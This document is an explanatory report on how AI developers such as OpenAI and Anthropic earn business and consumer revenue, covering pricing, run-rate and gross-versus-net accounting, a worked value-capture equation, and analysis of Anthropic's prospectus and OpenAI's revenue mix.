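# Business and consumer uses of AI: where the revenue and the productivity gains come from

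## How AI is sold to firms and to people, and what counts as a gain

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic develop large language models, programs that write text and computer code in response to instructions in ordinary language. Most people know them through chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Firms also build the models into their own software and run them as agents, which work through long tasks step by step, reading files and running other programs. The model developers earn business revenue, also called enterprise revenue, from organisations, and consumer revenue from individuals, through subscriptions or advertising.

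The benefit to either kind of customer is harder to establish. A law firm that buys a thousand licences hopes to do more work, or the same work at lower cost, and its profits should eventually reflect whether it did. A student who asks a free chatbot to explain a theorem also benefits, but pays nothing and has no accounts in which the benefit would appear. People who argue about whether AI "pays" often confuse these cases, citing a vendor's revenue as proof that its customers have become more productive, or a count of users as proof of revenue.

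### Ways of selling

OpenAI's *Pricing* page shows most of the ways AI is sold. The free plan limits messages, uploads and images. Go, the cheapest personal subscription, allows more of each, while Plus and Pro offer stronger models and allow heavier use. *OpenAI*, a company profile by the investor research firm Sacra, lists US prices of $8 a month for Go, $20 for Plus and $100 to $500 for Pro.

Advertising partly funds the cheapest plans in this range. In February 2026, OpenAI began showing ads to adults in the United States on the Free and Go plans, but not on the more expensive personal plans or any business plans, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI says in *Introducing ChatGPT Go* that it uses ads to help keep free and cheap access available. The advertiser, usually a firm, is the paying customer, but the money counts as consumer revenue because individuals see the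 ads.

Organisations usually start by buying seats, which are licences for one named user at a fixed monthly fee. A standard ChatGPT Business seat costs $20 to $25 a month, and large organisations negotiate their own price. Software developers mostly use the API, the interface through which a customer's program calls the model, rather than the chatbot. The vendor charges for API use by the token, a unit of text roughly the size of a word fragment, and the rate is higher for text the model writes than for text it reads. In October 2026, by Sacra's figures, having the model read 10 million tokens and write 1 million cost $30 on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $1.50 on the smaller GPT-6 Luna.

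Many business contracts now combine seat fees with charges for use. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, Anthropic's self-service enterprise plan starts at $20 a seat and bills model use on top at API rates, so a customer's spending can grow even if it hires no one. OpenAI sells its coding agent, Codex, to teams with no seat fee. Rolfes, interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, expects the subscription to disappear. That seems doubtful for individuals, since OpenAI made its flat-price Go plan available worldwide in January 2026.

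The two remaining routes go through other companies. A firm that already rents computing from Amazon can buy Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service under its existing purchasing arrangement. A customer of Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, may use an OpenAI model without dealing with OpenAI, because Notion calls the model through the API to run features in its own product.

AI sales don't divide neatly into business and consumer. A programmer who wants to use Claude heavily can buy Anthropic's personal Max plan, from $100 a month, or the employer can buy a premium seat on the Team plan for $100 a month on annual billing. The first sale looks like consumer revenue and the second is business revenue, though the work may be identical. The industry calls someone who pays personally for a tool and uses it professionally a prosumer, and vendors differ in where they divide business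 from consumer sales.

Consumer use of AI can also be recorded as business revenue. Suppose a company sells a meal-planning app to households for $10 a month and spends $3 of that on tokens. The model developer records the $3 as business revenue, even though the app's users are consumers. Total spending is still $10, because the household's $10 already covers the $3. This matters when statisticians try to measure AI's contribution to GDP, since adding the two companies' revenues would count the $3 twice.

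### Four quantities that people confuse

Vendor revenue is what the AI company earns. Usage is the number of users, messages or tokens. User productivity is output per hour worked, so measuring it requires data on both output and hours. User benefit is how much better off the user is after paying. For a firm, this is additional profit. For an individual, it is consumer surplus, which is how much a product is worth to the buyer beyond its price.

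Use and revenue diverge most easily. The 11 million tokens in the example above bring OpenAI either $30 or $1.50. Prices also fall over time. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens at its launch in March 2023, against $2 for GPT-6.1 Sol, so OpenAI must now process fifteen times as much input to earn the same amount from it. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, publishes rankings by tokens processed but cautions, as Sacra notes, that token volume does not translate directly into requests, users or spending. Some use brings the model's developer no fee. For example, Moonshot, a Chinese lab, publishes its Kimi models for others to download, and hosting companies such as Fireworks sell access to them.

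Revenue without a matching gain is harder to document, since few customers disclose their mistakes. In May 2026 the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) passed on an anonymous report from the news site Axios, in which a consultant described a client that had spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to set usage limits on its employees' Claude licences. The story is second-hand and may be exaggerated, but it shows that under metered pricing the vendor earns money whether or not the tokens produce anything the client wants.

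Revenue can still reasonably be taken as evidence of benefit, since firms choose to buy tokens and one that keeps buying presumably expects to come out ahead. This argument is stronger for metered AI than for software on long contracts. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, an article on the company's filing for its share sale, stresses that customers can leave at any time, and Rolfes calls the revenue repeatable but not necessarily contractual. That is a worry for investors, but it makes revenue somewhat better evidence of value, because customers who could stop each month are choosing to continue.

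But a firm's choice to buy AI reflects the gain it expects, and it may not know whether it is getting one. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, a consultancy's commentary, describes firms as struggling to show even the total cost of their AI, let alone its value. Some probably buy because their competitors do. Spending in the first year of a boom is weak evidence of a gain, but it becomes decent evidence if firms keep it up through several budget rounds.

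A productivity gain can benefit the worker, the employer or the client. Suppose an AI tool lets an analyst finish a report in three hours instead of four. Output per hour rises by a third, regardless of who benefits. If the analyst goes home early on the same salary, the analyst benefits. If the employer fills the hour with other paying work, the employer benefits. If every competitor has the same tool and the price of such reports drops by a quarter, the client benefits.

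### Run rate and recognised revenue

Even vendor revenue comes in more than one version. Recognised revenue is what a company books under accounting rules as it delivers its service over a quarter or a year. A run rate, or annualised revenue, scales a recent month or quarter up to a full year. Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, quoted by Willison (2026) and relying on an unnamed source, gave Anthropic's recipe: multiply the last 28 days of metered sales by 13, multiply the monthly take from subscriptions by 12, and add the two. (Thirteen periods of 28 days make 364 days.)

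Run rate and recognised revenue are the same for a company whose sales are flat, but they differ widely for a fast-growing one. A vendor that earns $100 million in January and grows by 10% every month would earn about $285 million in December, a run rate of $3.4 billion, but its recognised revenue for the year would be only $2.1 billion. The next year's revenue would be $3.4 billion if growth stopped in December, about $6.7 billion if it continued at 10% a month, and less than $3.4 billion if customers left. A run rate is useful for judging a young company's current sales, as long as nobody mistakes it for revenue already earned.

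People do mistake a run rate for actual revenue. Wingfield's *Why Tech ‘Run Rates’ Should Raise Eyebrows* cites WeWork, the office-rental company, whose filing for a share sale gave its run rate at the end of 2018 as $2.4 billion and, elsewhere, its actual revenue for that year as $1.8 billion. The gap can be wider at AI companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* compares that figure with second-quarter revenue equivalent to about $46 billion a year.

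Metered sales make annualised revenue less reliable still, because the calculation multiplies an unusual month as if it were typical. Willison calculated that the client with the half-billion-dollar bill would add $6 billion to annualised revenue. Kwok's multiplier of 13 would make it $6.5 billion, even though the client presumably set some spending limits soon afterwards.

### Gross and net reporting

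The revenue a developer reports from sales through a cloud provider depends on whether it counts them gross or net. Suppose a customer pays $100 for model use through such a provider, and the provider keeps $20. The developer records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense if it reports gross, or $80 of revenue if it reports net. Either way, it has $80 left to pay for its other expenses.

If running the model costs $50, both developers make $30 on the sale. That is 30% of revenue under gross reporting and 37.5% under net, so the developer with the larger revenue appears to have the lower margin. RevenueHub's *Principal/Agent Considerations (Gross vs. Net)* explains that the choice rarely affects net income but can change revenue and margin percentages a great deal.

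Under US rules, a company that controls a good or service before the customer receives it is a principal and must report its revenue gross. A company that only arranges for someone else to supply the good or service is an agent and must report only its fee. FASB (2016), the American accounting standard-setter, amended the standard to clarify this test. Signs of control include primary responsibility for delivering what was promised, the risk of holding unsold stock, and freedom to set the price. In FASB's example of an agent, a website takes a 10% commission on goods that suppliers price and ship themselves, so it has $10 of revenue on a $100 sale.

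AI sold through a cloud is a less clear-cut case than a parcel, because one company built the model while another may own the machines it runs on and bill the customer. Deloitte's *General Considerations*, a guide to the standard, says that companies must use judgement and apply the test separately to each distinct good or service, so one firm can be both principal and agent within the same contract. Anthropic regards itself as the principal and reports gross revenue, while OpenAI reports only its own share of certain partner sales, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). Francine McKenna, an accounting professor interviewed by Axios, said that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions. The effect on headline revenue can be modest. Axios' source estimated that switching to net reporting would cut Anthropic's figure by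 6–10%.

Double counting is a bigger problem for anyone adding up the industry's revenue. Suppose a customer spends $100 on a developer's model through a cloud provider, which keeps $20. If the developer is the principal and the cloud provider its agent, the developer reports $100 and the cloud provider $20, for a total of $120. If the cloud provider is the principal and the developer its supplier, the cloud provider reports $100 and the developer $80, for a total of $180.

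### The value-capture equation

Vendor accounts, however carefully drawn up, stop at the customer's payment. What the customer gains needs a calculation of its own, and for a firm it looks like this:

Net gain = (H × w × s) + M − F − C − P

H is the number of hours saved, and w is the hourly cost of labour, including pay and the employer's other costs. s is the share of those hours that the firm either uses for work that earns money or cuts from its wage bill. M is the margin on extra or better output. F is the AI vendor's fees, C is the cost of integrating the tool and checking its work, and P is the amount that goes to customers through lower prices or to workers through higher pay.

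It is easy to count the same money twice. If a saved hour goes into additional paid work, the first term already counts the cost of that hour as a gain, so M should include only the margin above that cost. If a study has already subtracted checking time from the hours saved, C should leave that time out.

This example applies it to a firm with 1,000 office staff, using invented numbers. An AI assistant saves each person two hours a week over 45 working weeks, or 90,000 hours a year in total. At $50 an hour for labour, that time is worth $4.5 million if the firm can use all of it. Seats at $25 a month cost $300,000 a year, metered use costs another $300,000, and training and technical work cost $350,000. Reviewers, who would otherwise be doing paying work, spend 9,000 hours checking output, at a cost of $450,000. Better documents win extra business with a margin of $100,000, and the firm gives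 up $200,000 in pay rises and discounts.

| Invented example, per year | 60% of saved hours put to use | 20% of saved hours put to use |
|---|---|---|
| Saved hours put to use or cut | $2,700,000 | $900,000 |
| Margin on extra or better output | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Fees | −$600,000 | −$600,000 |
| Integration and checking | −$800,000 | −$800,000 |
| Passed to customers and workers | −$200,000 | −$200,000 |
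| **Net gain to the firm** | **$1,200,000** | **−$600,000** |

The firm breaks even when it puts a third of the saved hours to use. A firm losing money on the tool would probably not give raises and discounts because of it. If P is set to zero for that reason, the threshold falls to about 29%, and the firm in the right-hand column still loses $400,000.

In both columns the vendor earns $600,000, the staff use the same number of tokens, and a study timing the work would find the same two hours saved. The columns differ only in s, which is also the hardest term for outsiders to observe. A low value is quite plausible because the 90,000 hours saved, though equal to the working time of 50 full-time employees, are spread a few minutes at a time across a thousand people, and no single job goes away. Staff may spend the hours the firm fails to use on more careful work or an easier afternoon, which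 benefits them without adding to the firm's profit.

Fees can also change. If staff use the assistant more and the metered part of the bill doubles to $600,000, but they save no more time, the firm must put 40% of the saved hours to use just to break even.

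## Anthropic: what a prospectus shows about selling to businesses

Anthropic sells mainly to organisations. Before it could sell shares to the public, it had to publish detailed accounts in a registration statement, the document in which a US company describes its business, finances and risks to investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, included accounts to the end of June. A week later, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added unaudited third-quarter figures.

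Anthropic sold shares at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion, and trading began on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The price was above the planned range of $70 to $78 and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) put the first day's close at just over $97.

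At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about 43 times the $35.3 billion of revenue it had recognised in the twelve months to September, and 19 times its annualised revenue at the end of October, which Sacra estimates at $80 billion. Either way, buyers were paying for growth, so the share price is much better evidence of what investors expect firms to spend on AI than of what firms have gained from it.

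### Revenue and operating result

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023, its first year of commercial sales, to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The company has taken in more revenue in each quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025.

| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
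| First quarter | $4.7 billion | 132% | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | 144% | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | 47% | −$0.6 billion |

The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business, including research. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic attributes its $567 million third-quarter operating loss mainly to two expenses. It spent $5.0 billion on computing bought at short notice, which costs more than capacity reserved years ahead, and recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half came mostly from an accounting charge, recorded because notes and other instruments that convert into Anthropic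 shares rose in value.

Anthropic's customers as a group pay several times what it costs to serve them. Kahn puts the cost of the tokens it served to customers at $2.4 billion in the first half, about 15% of revenue, though developing future models cost far more. The revenue is therefore somewhat better evidence of value than it would be if Anthropic were subsidizing its customers overall. Some heavy users on flat-price plans may still cost more than they pay.

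### How much individuals pay

Anthropic reports revenue under two headings, usage and subscriptions. *I finally know why Anthropic doesn't care about users* (GeekPark, 2026), a Chinese technology outlet's reading of the prospectus, puts 2025 revenue at $3.8 billion from usage (83%) and $0.8 billion from subscriptions (17%). Sacra's figures for the first nine months of 2026 are $26.3 billion from usage (79%) and $6.9 billion from subscriptions (21%). Subtracting the first half from the nine months puts subscriptions at about 22% of third-quarter revenue. This rising share does not fit Rolfes's forecast to Morningstar that the subscription will disappear.

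The subscription figure includes both the Pro and Max plans that individuals buy and the Team and Enterprise plans that organisations buy, and GeekPark reports that the prospectus does not separate them. Personal subscriptions are therefore less than 21% of revenue, perhaps much less. This means the split between usage and subscriptions does not match the split between business and consumer revenue, though Kahn comes close to treating them as the same by describing metered revenue as money from enterprise customers and contrasting it with individual subscriptions.

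That ceiling applies only to subscriptions, but individuals can also pay by the token. A Pro subscriber who reaches the plan's limit can buy more use, and a hobbyist can open an API account. The consumer share could exceed 21% if Anthropic records these payments as usage and they total more than organisations pay for seats. If seats account for a quarter of subscription revenue, individuals would have to spend more than $1.7 billion on metered use in nine months for that to happen. This seems unlikely, but the two headings don't rule it out.

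Customer size gives a safer upper limit on how much individuals paid Anthropic directly. According to Sacra, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September, and together they provided $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. Anthropic counts these customers by organisation, and hardly any private person spends $100,000 a year on AI. Individuals could therefore have paid at most the other 26%, about $9.2 billion, by subscription or by the token.

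Small firms also contribute to that 26%, but it is hard to tell how much. Sacra counts about 40 million smaller customers, who would have spent an average of $230 each over the year, slightly less than twelve months of the $20 Pro plan. Most of them must be people rather than companies. Yet 100,000 small firms spending $50,000 each would supply more than half of the $9.2 billion while making up only 0.25% of the customers. These numbers are consistent with a consumer share in the teens or lower.

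Before the public filing, Rolfes told Morningstar that enterprise accounted for roughly 80% of revenue, and MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* put institutional clients' share at more than 80%. Those figures describe who buys, while the 79% for usage describes how customers pay, so the similar numbers don't confirm each other.

### Large customers and cloud providers

The number of customers spending more than $100,000 rose from about 20 at the end of 2023 to just over 950 in September 2025, according to GeekPark, and reached 11,900 a year later. More than 1,900 of these customers spend over $1 million and about 250 spend over $10 million, according to Rijo.

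A few customers still provide much of Anthropic's revenue. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that two unnamed customers each provided 12% of revenue in 2025, or about $550 million. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer exceeded 10%, but the five largest together provided about 25%, or $8.3 billion, an average of $1.7 billion each.

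Anthropic's dependence on its largest customers seems to be easing. Sacra says that customers outside the top five provided 79% of third-quarter revenue. If the top five were the same customers in both periods, their share of revenue fell from about 29% in the first half to 21% in the third quarter. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that some customers' share of revenue may rise again.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude through their cloud services, alongside rival models. These sales made up about 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to GeekPark, and McEachran gives 48% for the first nine months of 2026. If three companies supply 48% of revenue, at least one of them supplies more than 10%, so Anthropic must count the firm that holds the cloud account as the customer, not the cloud provider. This is reasonable, since that firm decides how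 much to use. But the concentration figures therefore don't show Anthropic's dependence on three distributors, one of which, Google, also sells its own Gemini models to the same buyers.

### Spending per user

Most office workers with a Claude licence cost their employers little. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, users on Claude Enterprise plans who did not use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of Claude Code users on the same plans spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month.

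GeekPark's own summary omits "top 5%" and says business users of Claude Code in general spend 20 times as much as ordinary users. The comparison is between the heaviest coders and the average non-coder, so it doesn't show what a typical programmer spends, which could be far less.

Even so, it helps to explain why usage brings in so much of the revenue. A firm needs only six heavy coders at $1,500 a month each to spend $100,000 a year, compared with more than 110 office users at $75. A coding agent uses far more tokens than a chatbot, so the bill reflects how much work people delegate to it. Judging whether the resulting code is worth the money requires separate evidence.

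### Net revenue retention

Software companies often report net revenue retention, which compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same customers paid a year earlier, counting those who have left as zero. At 100%, increases and losses cancel out. Anthropic's was about 900% at the end of September 2026, meaning that the customers it had a year earlier now spend nine times as much. Total revenue in the third quarter was about twelve times its level a year before, so increased spending by those customers probably accounts for more than half of current sales.

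Retention is an average weighted by spending, so it can look excellent even if most customers haven't increased their spending. For example, ten customers might each spend $100 in one year. The next year, one leaves, eight still spend $100 and one spends $8,200. Total spending rises from $1,000 to $9,000, so retention is 900%.

According to GeekPark, Anthropic excludes Pro and Max subscribers from the calculation on the grounds that a fixed-price subscription doesn't show the expansion and contraction the figure is meant to measure. That is fair for expansion, because someone on a $20 plan can't easily become a $180 customer. It is less convincing for contraction, because a person who cancels has cut their spending to zero. The 900% therefore covers only business customers and doesn't show how many individuals give up Claude after a few months.

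The exclusion can also inflate the figure. If a programmer cancels a $100-a-month Max subscription when their employer, already a customer, adds a seat and spends $150 a month on the same work, Anthropic gains $50 a month. But the retention calculation includes the full $150 as expansion and ignores the lost $100.

### Free users as a marketing cost

Claude has no advertising, so its free users bring in no revenue. Anthropic records the cost of their computing under sales and marketing, along with cloud partners' fees, its own advertising and staff, according to GeekPark. Sales and marketing expenses totaled $3.8 billion in the first half of 2026, and the prospectus gives no separate figure for free use.

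This choice doesn't affect the operating result, but it makes serving customers look cheaper. If, say, $1 billion of the $3.8 billion went on free users, answering all requests, from paying and free users, would cost 21% of revenue instead of 15%.

Treating free use as marketing makes commercial sense. Anthropic attributes much of Claude's spread to software developers and other professionals who tried it themselves and then pressed their employers to adopt it, which has let the company manage with a smaller sales force. A programmer might start on the free plan, move to Pro and later persuade a team to buy Enterprise seats and pay for Claude Code by usage. Almost all the revenue comes from that last step, so the low consumer share understates how much Anthropic's business sales depend on individual users.

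Anthropic acknowledges that free users may never pay and that its free plan may draw people away from paid ones. It also warns that competitors with larger consumer businesses could win over the individuals whose use of Claude leads businesses to adopt it. MediaPost cites a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 5.4% of US internet users will use Claude in 2026, against 36.6% for ChatGPT.

### Who uses a resold model

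The largest business customers may not be the main users of the AI they buy. Rijo's examples of products built on Claude include a retailer's customer service bot and an advertising agency's reporting system. The retailer's shoppers use Claude without paying for it, while the agency's staff use it at work. Anthropic earns business revenue from both companies.

Programming tools are probably the biggest case. *Anthropic's prospectus tells all* (QbitAI, 2026), another Chinese outlet's reading of the filing, cites an earlier press report that some investors believed Anthropic's two largest customers were Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. Anthropic has not named the customers, so this is a guess, but it is plausible because both companies sell Claude inside their own tools and Claude is strongest at coding.

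If the guess is right, some of Anthropic's "business revenue" in 2025 began as personal spending, because individual programmers as well as employers pay for both products. If individuals accounted for half of the Claude use that the two companies bought, 12% of Anthropic's revenue that year would have come indirectly from individuals, on top of whatever they paid for Pro and Max. For comparison, all subscriptions, including those of organisations, brought in 17%. The earlier ceiling of 26% therefore applies only to what individuals pay Anthropic directly, and the share they ultimately fund could be higher.

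The label "business revenue" therefore identifies who pays Anthropic's invoice, but it doesn't establish that a firm used the model in its own work.

Resale also weakens the link between revenue and value. A start-up with plenty of investors' money may charge its users less than it pays for tokens, in which case part of Anthropic's revenue comes from those investors. On the other hand, QbitAI points out that Cursor and Copilot both let users choose among several developers' models, so people who pick Claude there could easily have picked another. That choice is weaker evidence of Claude's value to them if the reseller charges a flat fee, because a user may then pick the most expensive model at no extra cost.

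Resellers can also change supplier. Cursor built its own model, Composer 2.5, on Moonshot's freely downloadable Kimi K2.5. Sacra cites a *Forbes* report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began selling a competing legal product. Anthropic lost that revenue, though Spellbook's customers may have noticed little difference.

### Price cuts, slower growth and value to customers

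Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. Without these reductions, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%, assuming customers had used just as much at the higher prices. The lower prices and discounts therefore explain only a small part of the slowdown from 144%.

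They do show how revenue and value can move in opposite directions. Anthropic states that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. If a firm used to pay $100 for a set of tasks, it now pays $60 for the same set, and Anthropic's revenue falls by the $40 the firm saves. Revenue would stay level only if the firm delegated two-thirds more tasks, and the extra ones would probably be tasks it hadn't thought worth paying for at the old price.

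The rest of the slowdown probably has several causes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blogger's close reading of the prospectus, points to users' dislike of several Claude Opus models, a strong rival in OpenAI's Astra, and customers' concerns about data retention with Anthropic's Fable model. He also mentions claims that use dips in the third quarter anyway, and expects growth to pick up again in the fourth. If he is right, firms were still interested in AI but some of their spending went to competitors, so neither a rise nor a fall in Anthropic's revenue is a good guide to how much value businesses get from AI as a whole.

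Customers are free to switch. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) finds that more than 80% of current revenue comes from models no more than six months old. According to Sacra, revenue under contract but not yet recognised was $13.8 billion at the end of September, which is less than Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter. Customers' continued spending is still some evidence of value, but a quarter of the revenue comes from just five buyers, who may be judging only what they can resell.

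Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Those customers presumably found Claude useful, but stricter enforcement would remove their spending.

Surveys of buyers are less encouraging than the sales figures. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, which concluded that "the value didn't arrive" after they invested in AI. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by almost half in the following months. Both can be true because a survey typically gives every company equal weight, while revenue depends more on the companies that spend the most. A thousand firms may be disappointed with their AI office assistants at $75 a month per user while a much smaller number of software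 companies, satisfied or at least still hopeful, spend enough to double Anthropic's sales.

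## OpenAI: from consumer subscriptions to an even split

Until this year, most of OpenAI's revenue came from individuals paying for ChatGPT, but individuals and organisations now contribute about equally. OpenAI is privately held and publishes no accounts, so the revenue figures come from executives' remarks, leaked documents and anonymous sources, and some of the figures conflict.

### The mix since 2024

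In October 2024 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said that roughly 75% of the business came from paying consumers (Gulf News, *OpenAI CFO says 75 per cent of its revenue comes from paying*). The consumer share was about 70% in 2025, when OpenAI expected revenue of around $13 billion (Briefly, *Top OpenAI exec dishes at a Goldman Sachs conference*). Friar told shareholders in August 2026 that the company had "entered the year at 60-40" (The Next Web, *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*). By 10 November she was describing the split as even (杨, 2026, *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*, a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report).

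OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, up nearly 50% from the second quarter and almost three times that of a year earlier, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

Consumers' share of OpenAI's revenue fell even though they were spending more. If the 70/30 split held for all of 2025, individuals paid OpenAI about $9 billion that year and organisations paid about $4 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, each group paid about $5 billion, or $20 billion a year each. At that pace, consumer revenue had more than doubled and business revenue had grown fivefold.

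### What firms bought

Friar credited the growth in business sales to coding tools, security products and Dots, OpenAI's agents for firms. She also said that products for small and medium-sized firms grew more in the third quarter than in the previous six quarters combined, but she gave no starting figure, so they may still add little to total sales. Coding probably adds more. Codex had 25 million users by September, according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Offers AI For Chip Design, Touts Cost Advantage Over Open-Source*.

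Friar said that OpenAI also cut the price of its cheaper Luna model by 80%, which helped raise the model's use about tenfold. If use is measured in tokens and customers kept the same ratio of input to output tokens, ten times the use at a fifth of the price would double the model's revenue.

Buyers seem to have become more careful about spending. Friar told shareholders that firms had moved from encouraging staff to use as many tokens as possible, known as "tokenmaxxing", to watching the cost of what they get. In September she said OpenAI was experimenting with charging for business outcomes instead of use. A vendor paid that way would have to measure the customer's gain before billing, which few vendors now attempt.

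### Whether business had already overtaken consumers

Friar's November statement does not fit easily with her earlier ones. In August she told shareholders that business revenue had passed consumer revenue, and in September she said that the two had been roughly even by the middle of the year. 新浪网's *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said on 4 November that business customers provided more than half. His remark is compatible with Friar's November statement, since a share of 52% is both "more than half" and about half.

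The summer statements are harder to fit with the growth rates Friar gave in November, when she said business sales had doubled over the quarter and consumer sales had risen by 20%. OpenAI's run rate was $40 billion in July, 20% above June, which puts June at about $33 billion. At the end of September it was $50 billion. These figures fit her growth rates only if business sales grew from $12.5 billion to $25 billion and consumer sales from about $21 billion to $25 billion. That gives the even split of November, but it means business was only 38% of the total in June.

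If the split was even in June, a 20% rise would take consumer sales to $20 billion by September. Business sales would have made up the other $30 billion, or 60%, and would have grown by 80% instead of doubling. The business share at the end of the quarter was probably between 50% and 60%.

### Revenue per user and per subscriber

ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, so $5 billion of quarterly consumer revenue is about $1.40 per user per month. The average audience over the quarter was smaller, because ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users only in July, according to *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026). With 1.1 billion users, the figure is $1.50, or $1.20 if consumers provided only 40% of revenue. The same calculation for 2025, with 700 million weekly users, gives about $1.10, so OpenAI now earns somewhat more per user.

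Nearly all of this comes from a small minority of users. OpenAI said in early December that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers, one for every twelve weekly users. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) points out that this figure includes business plans, while the 50 million announced in February, which news reports used for comparison, covered only personal plans.

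A fairer comparison includes the nine million paying business users that OpenAI also announced in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. With them included, the number of paying users rose 70%, from about 59 million to 100 million. Weekly users rose by a third, from 900 million to 1.2 billion, so a larger share of them now pay.

OpenAI hasn't said how many of the 100 million are individuals. The table shows what an average personal subscriber would have paid per month in the third quarter under several assumptions, after subtracting about $250 million for advertising.

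| Personal subscribers | Consumers provide 50% of revenue | Consumers provide 40% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 90 million | $18 | $14 |
| 80 million | $20 | $16 |
| 70 million | $23 | $18 |

These averages are high, given that Go costs $8 a month and Plus $20, which suggests that Pro subscribers, who pay $100 or more, contribute a lot of the revenue. For example, if 50 of every 100 subscribers had Go, 45 had Plus and five had Pro at $100, the average would be $18, and the five Pro subscribers would supply 28% of the revenue. Few people spend $100 a month for help with recipes and homework, so many Pro subscribers are probably prosumers, who use ChatGPT for work.

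The true average could differ because OpenAI charges less in some countries and the weekly-user count may include people whose employers pay for their seats. OpenAI also had fewer subscribers in July than in December, which would raise the average for the quarter. None of these figures includes the cost of answering free users' questions, so they show revenue per person, not profit.

### Advertising, with Google as the comparison

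OpenAI uses advertising to earn money from the eleven in twelve users who don't subscribe. When it announced its ad tests, the company promised to label ads, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and give advertisers no influence over those answers. The Next Web reported in August that, six months after the tests began, ad sales were approaching a run rate of $1 billion. That is about 2% of OpenAI's current total run rate.

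Spread over the 1.1 billion people who don't pay, $1 billion is about 90 cents each a year, so one Go subscriber at $96 a year brings in about as much as a hundred free users. But the ads ran only in the United States at first, so each person who saw them must have brought in much more than 90 cents.

Google shows how much larger the sum can become. It offers free AI answers at the top of its search results and sells ads around them. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $198 billion of revenue from search and related advertising in 2024. Even if all of the roughly five billion people online outside China used Google, that would be about $40 per person. If ChatGPT earned $40 a year from each non-paying user, advertising would bring in $44 billion a year, almost as much as OpenAI's whole business does now.

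OpenAI is a long way from that and may never get there. Someone who searches for "cheap flights to Lisbon" is close to buying something, unlike most people who ask a chatbot to check an essay. Google has also spent more than two decades signing up advertisers and building auctions in which they bid for each search. Its example shows that advertising can pay for free AI, but most of Google's ad revenue predates its AI answers, and Alphabet's 2024 accounts don't separate the ads shown beside those answers from the rest.

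### A run rate of $70 billion or $50 billion

On 29 September, the Axios article *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached almost $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. A sudden fall in sales can't explain the difference, because OpenAI told investors that it had ended September at roughly $50 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

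Accounting might explain the gap. 董, citing Bloomberg, explains in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”* that OpenAI reports sales through Microsoft and some other partners net of the partners' share, while Anthropic reports gross sales. Someone comparing the two companies could have added the partners' share to OpenAI's figure, but this would explain the whole gap only if partners kept $20 billion a year.

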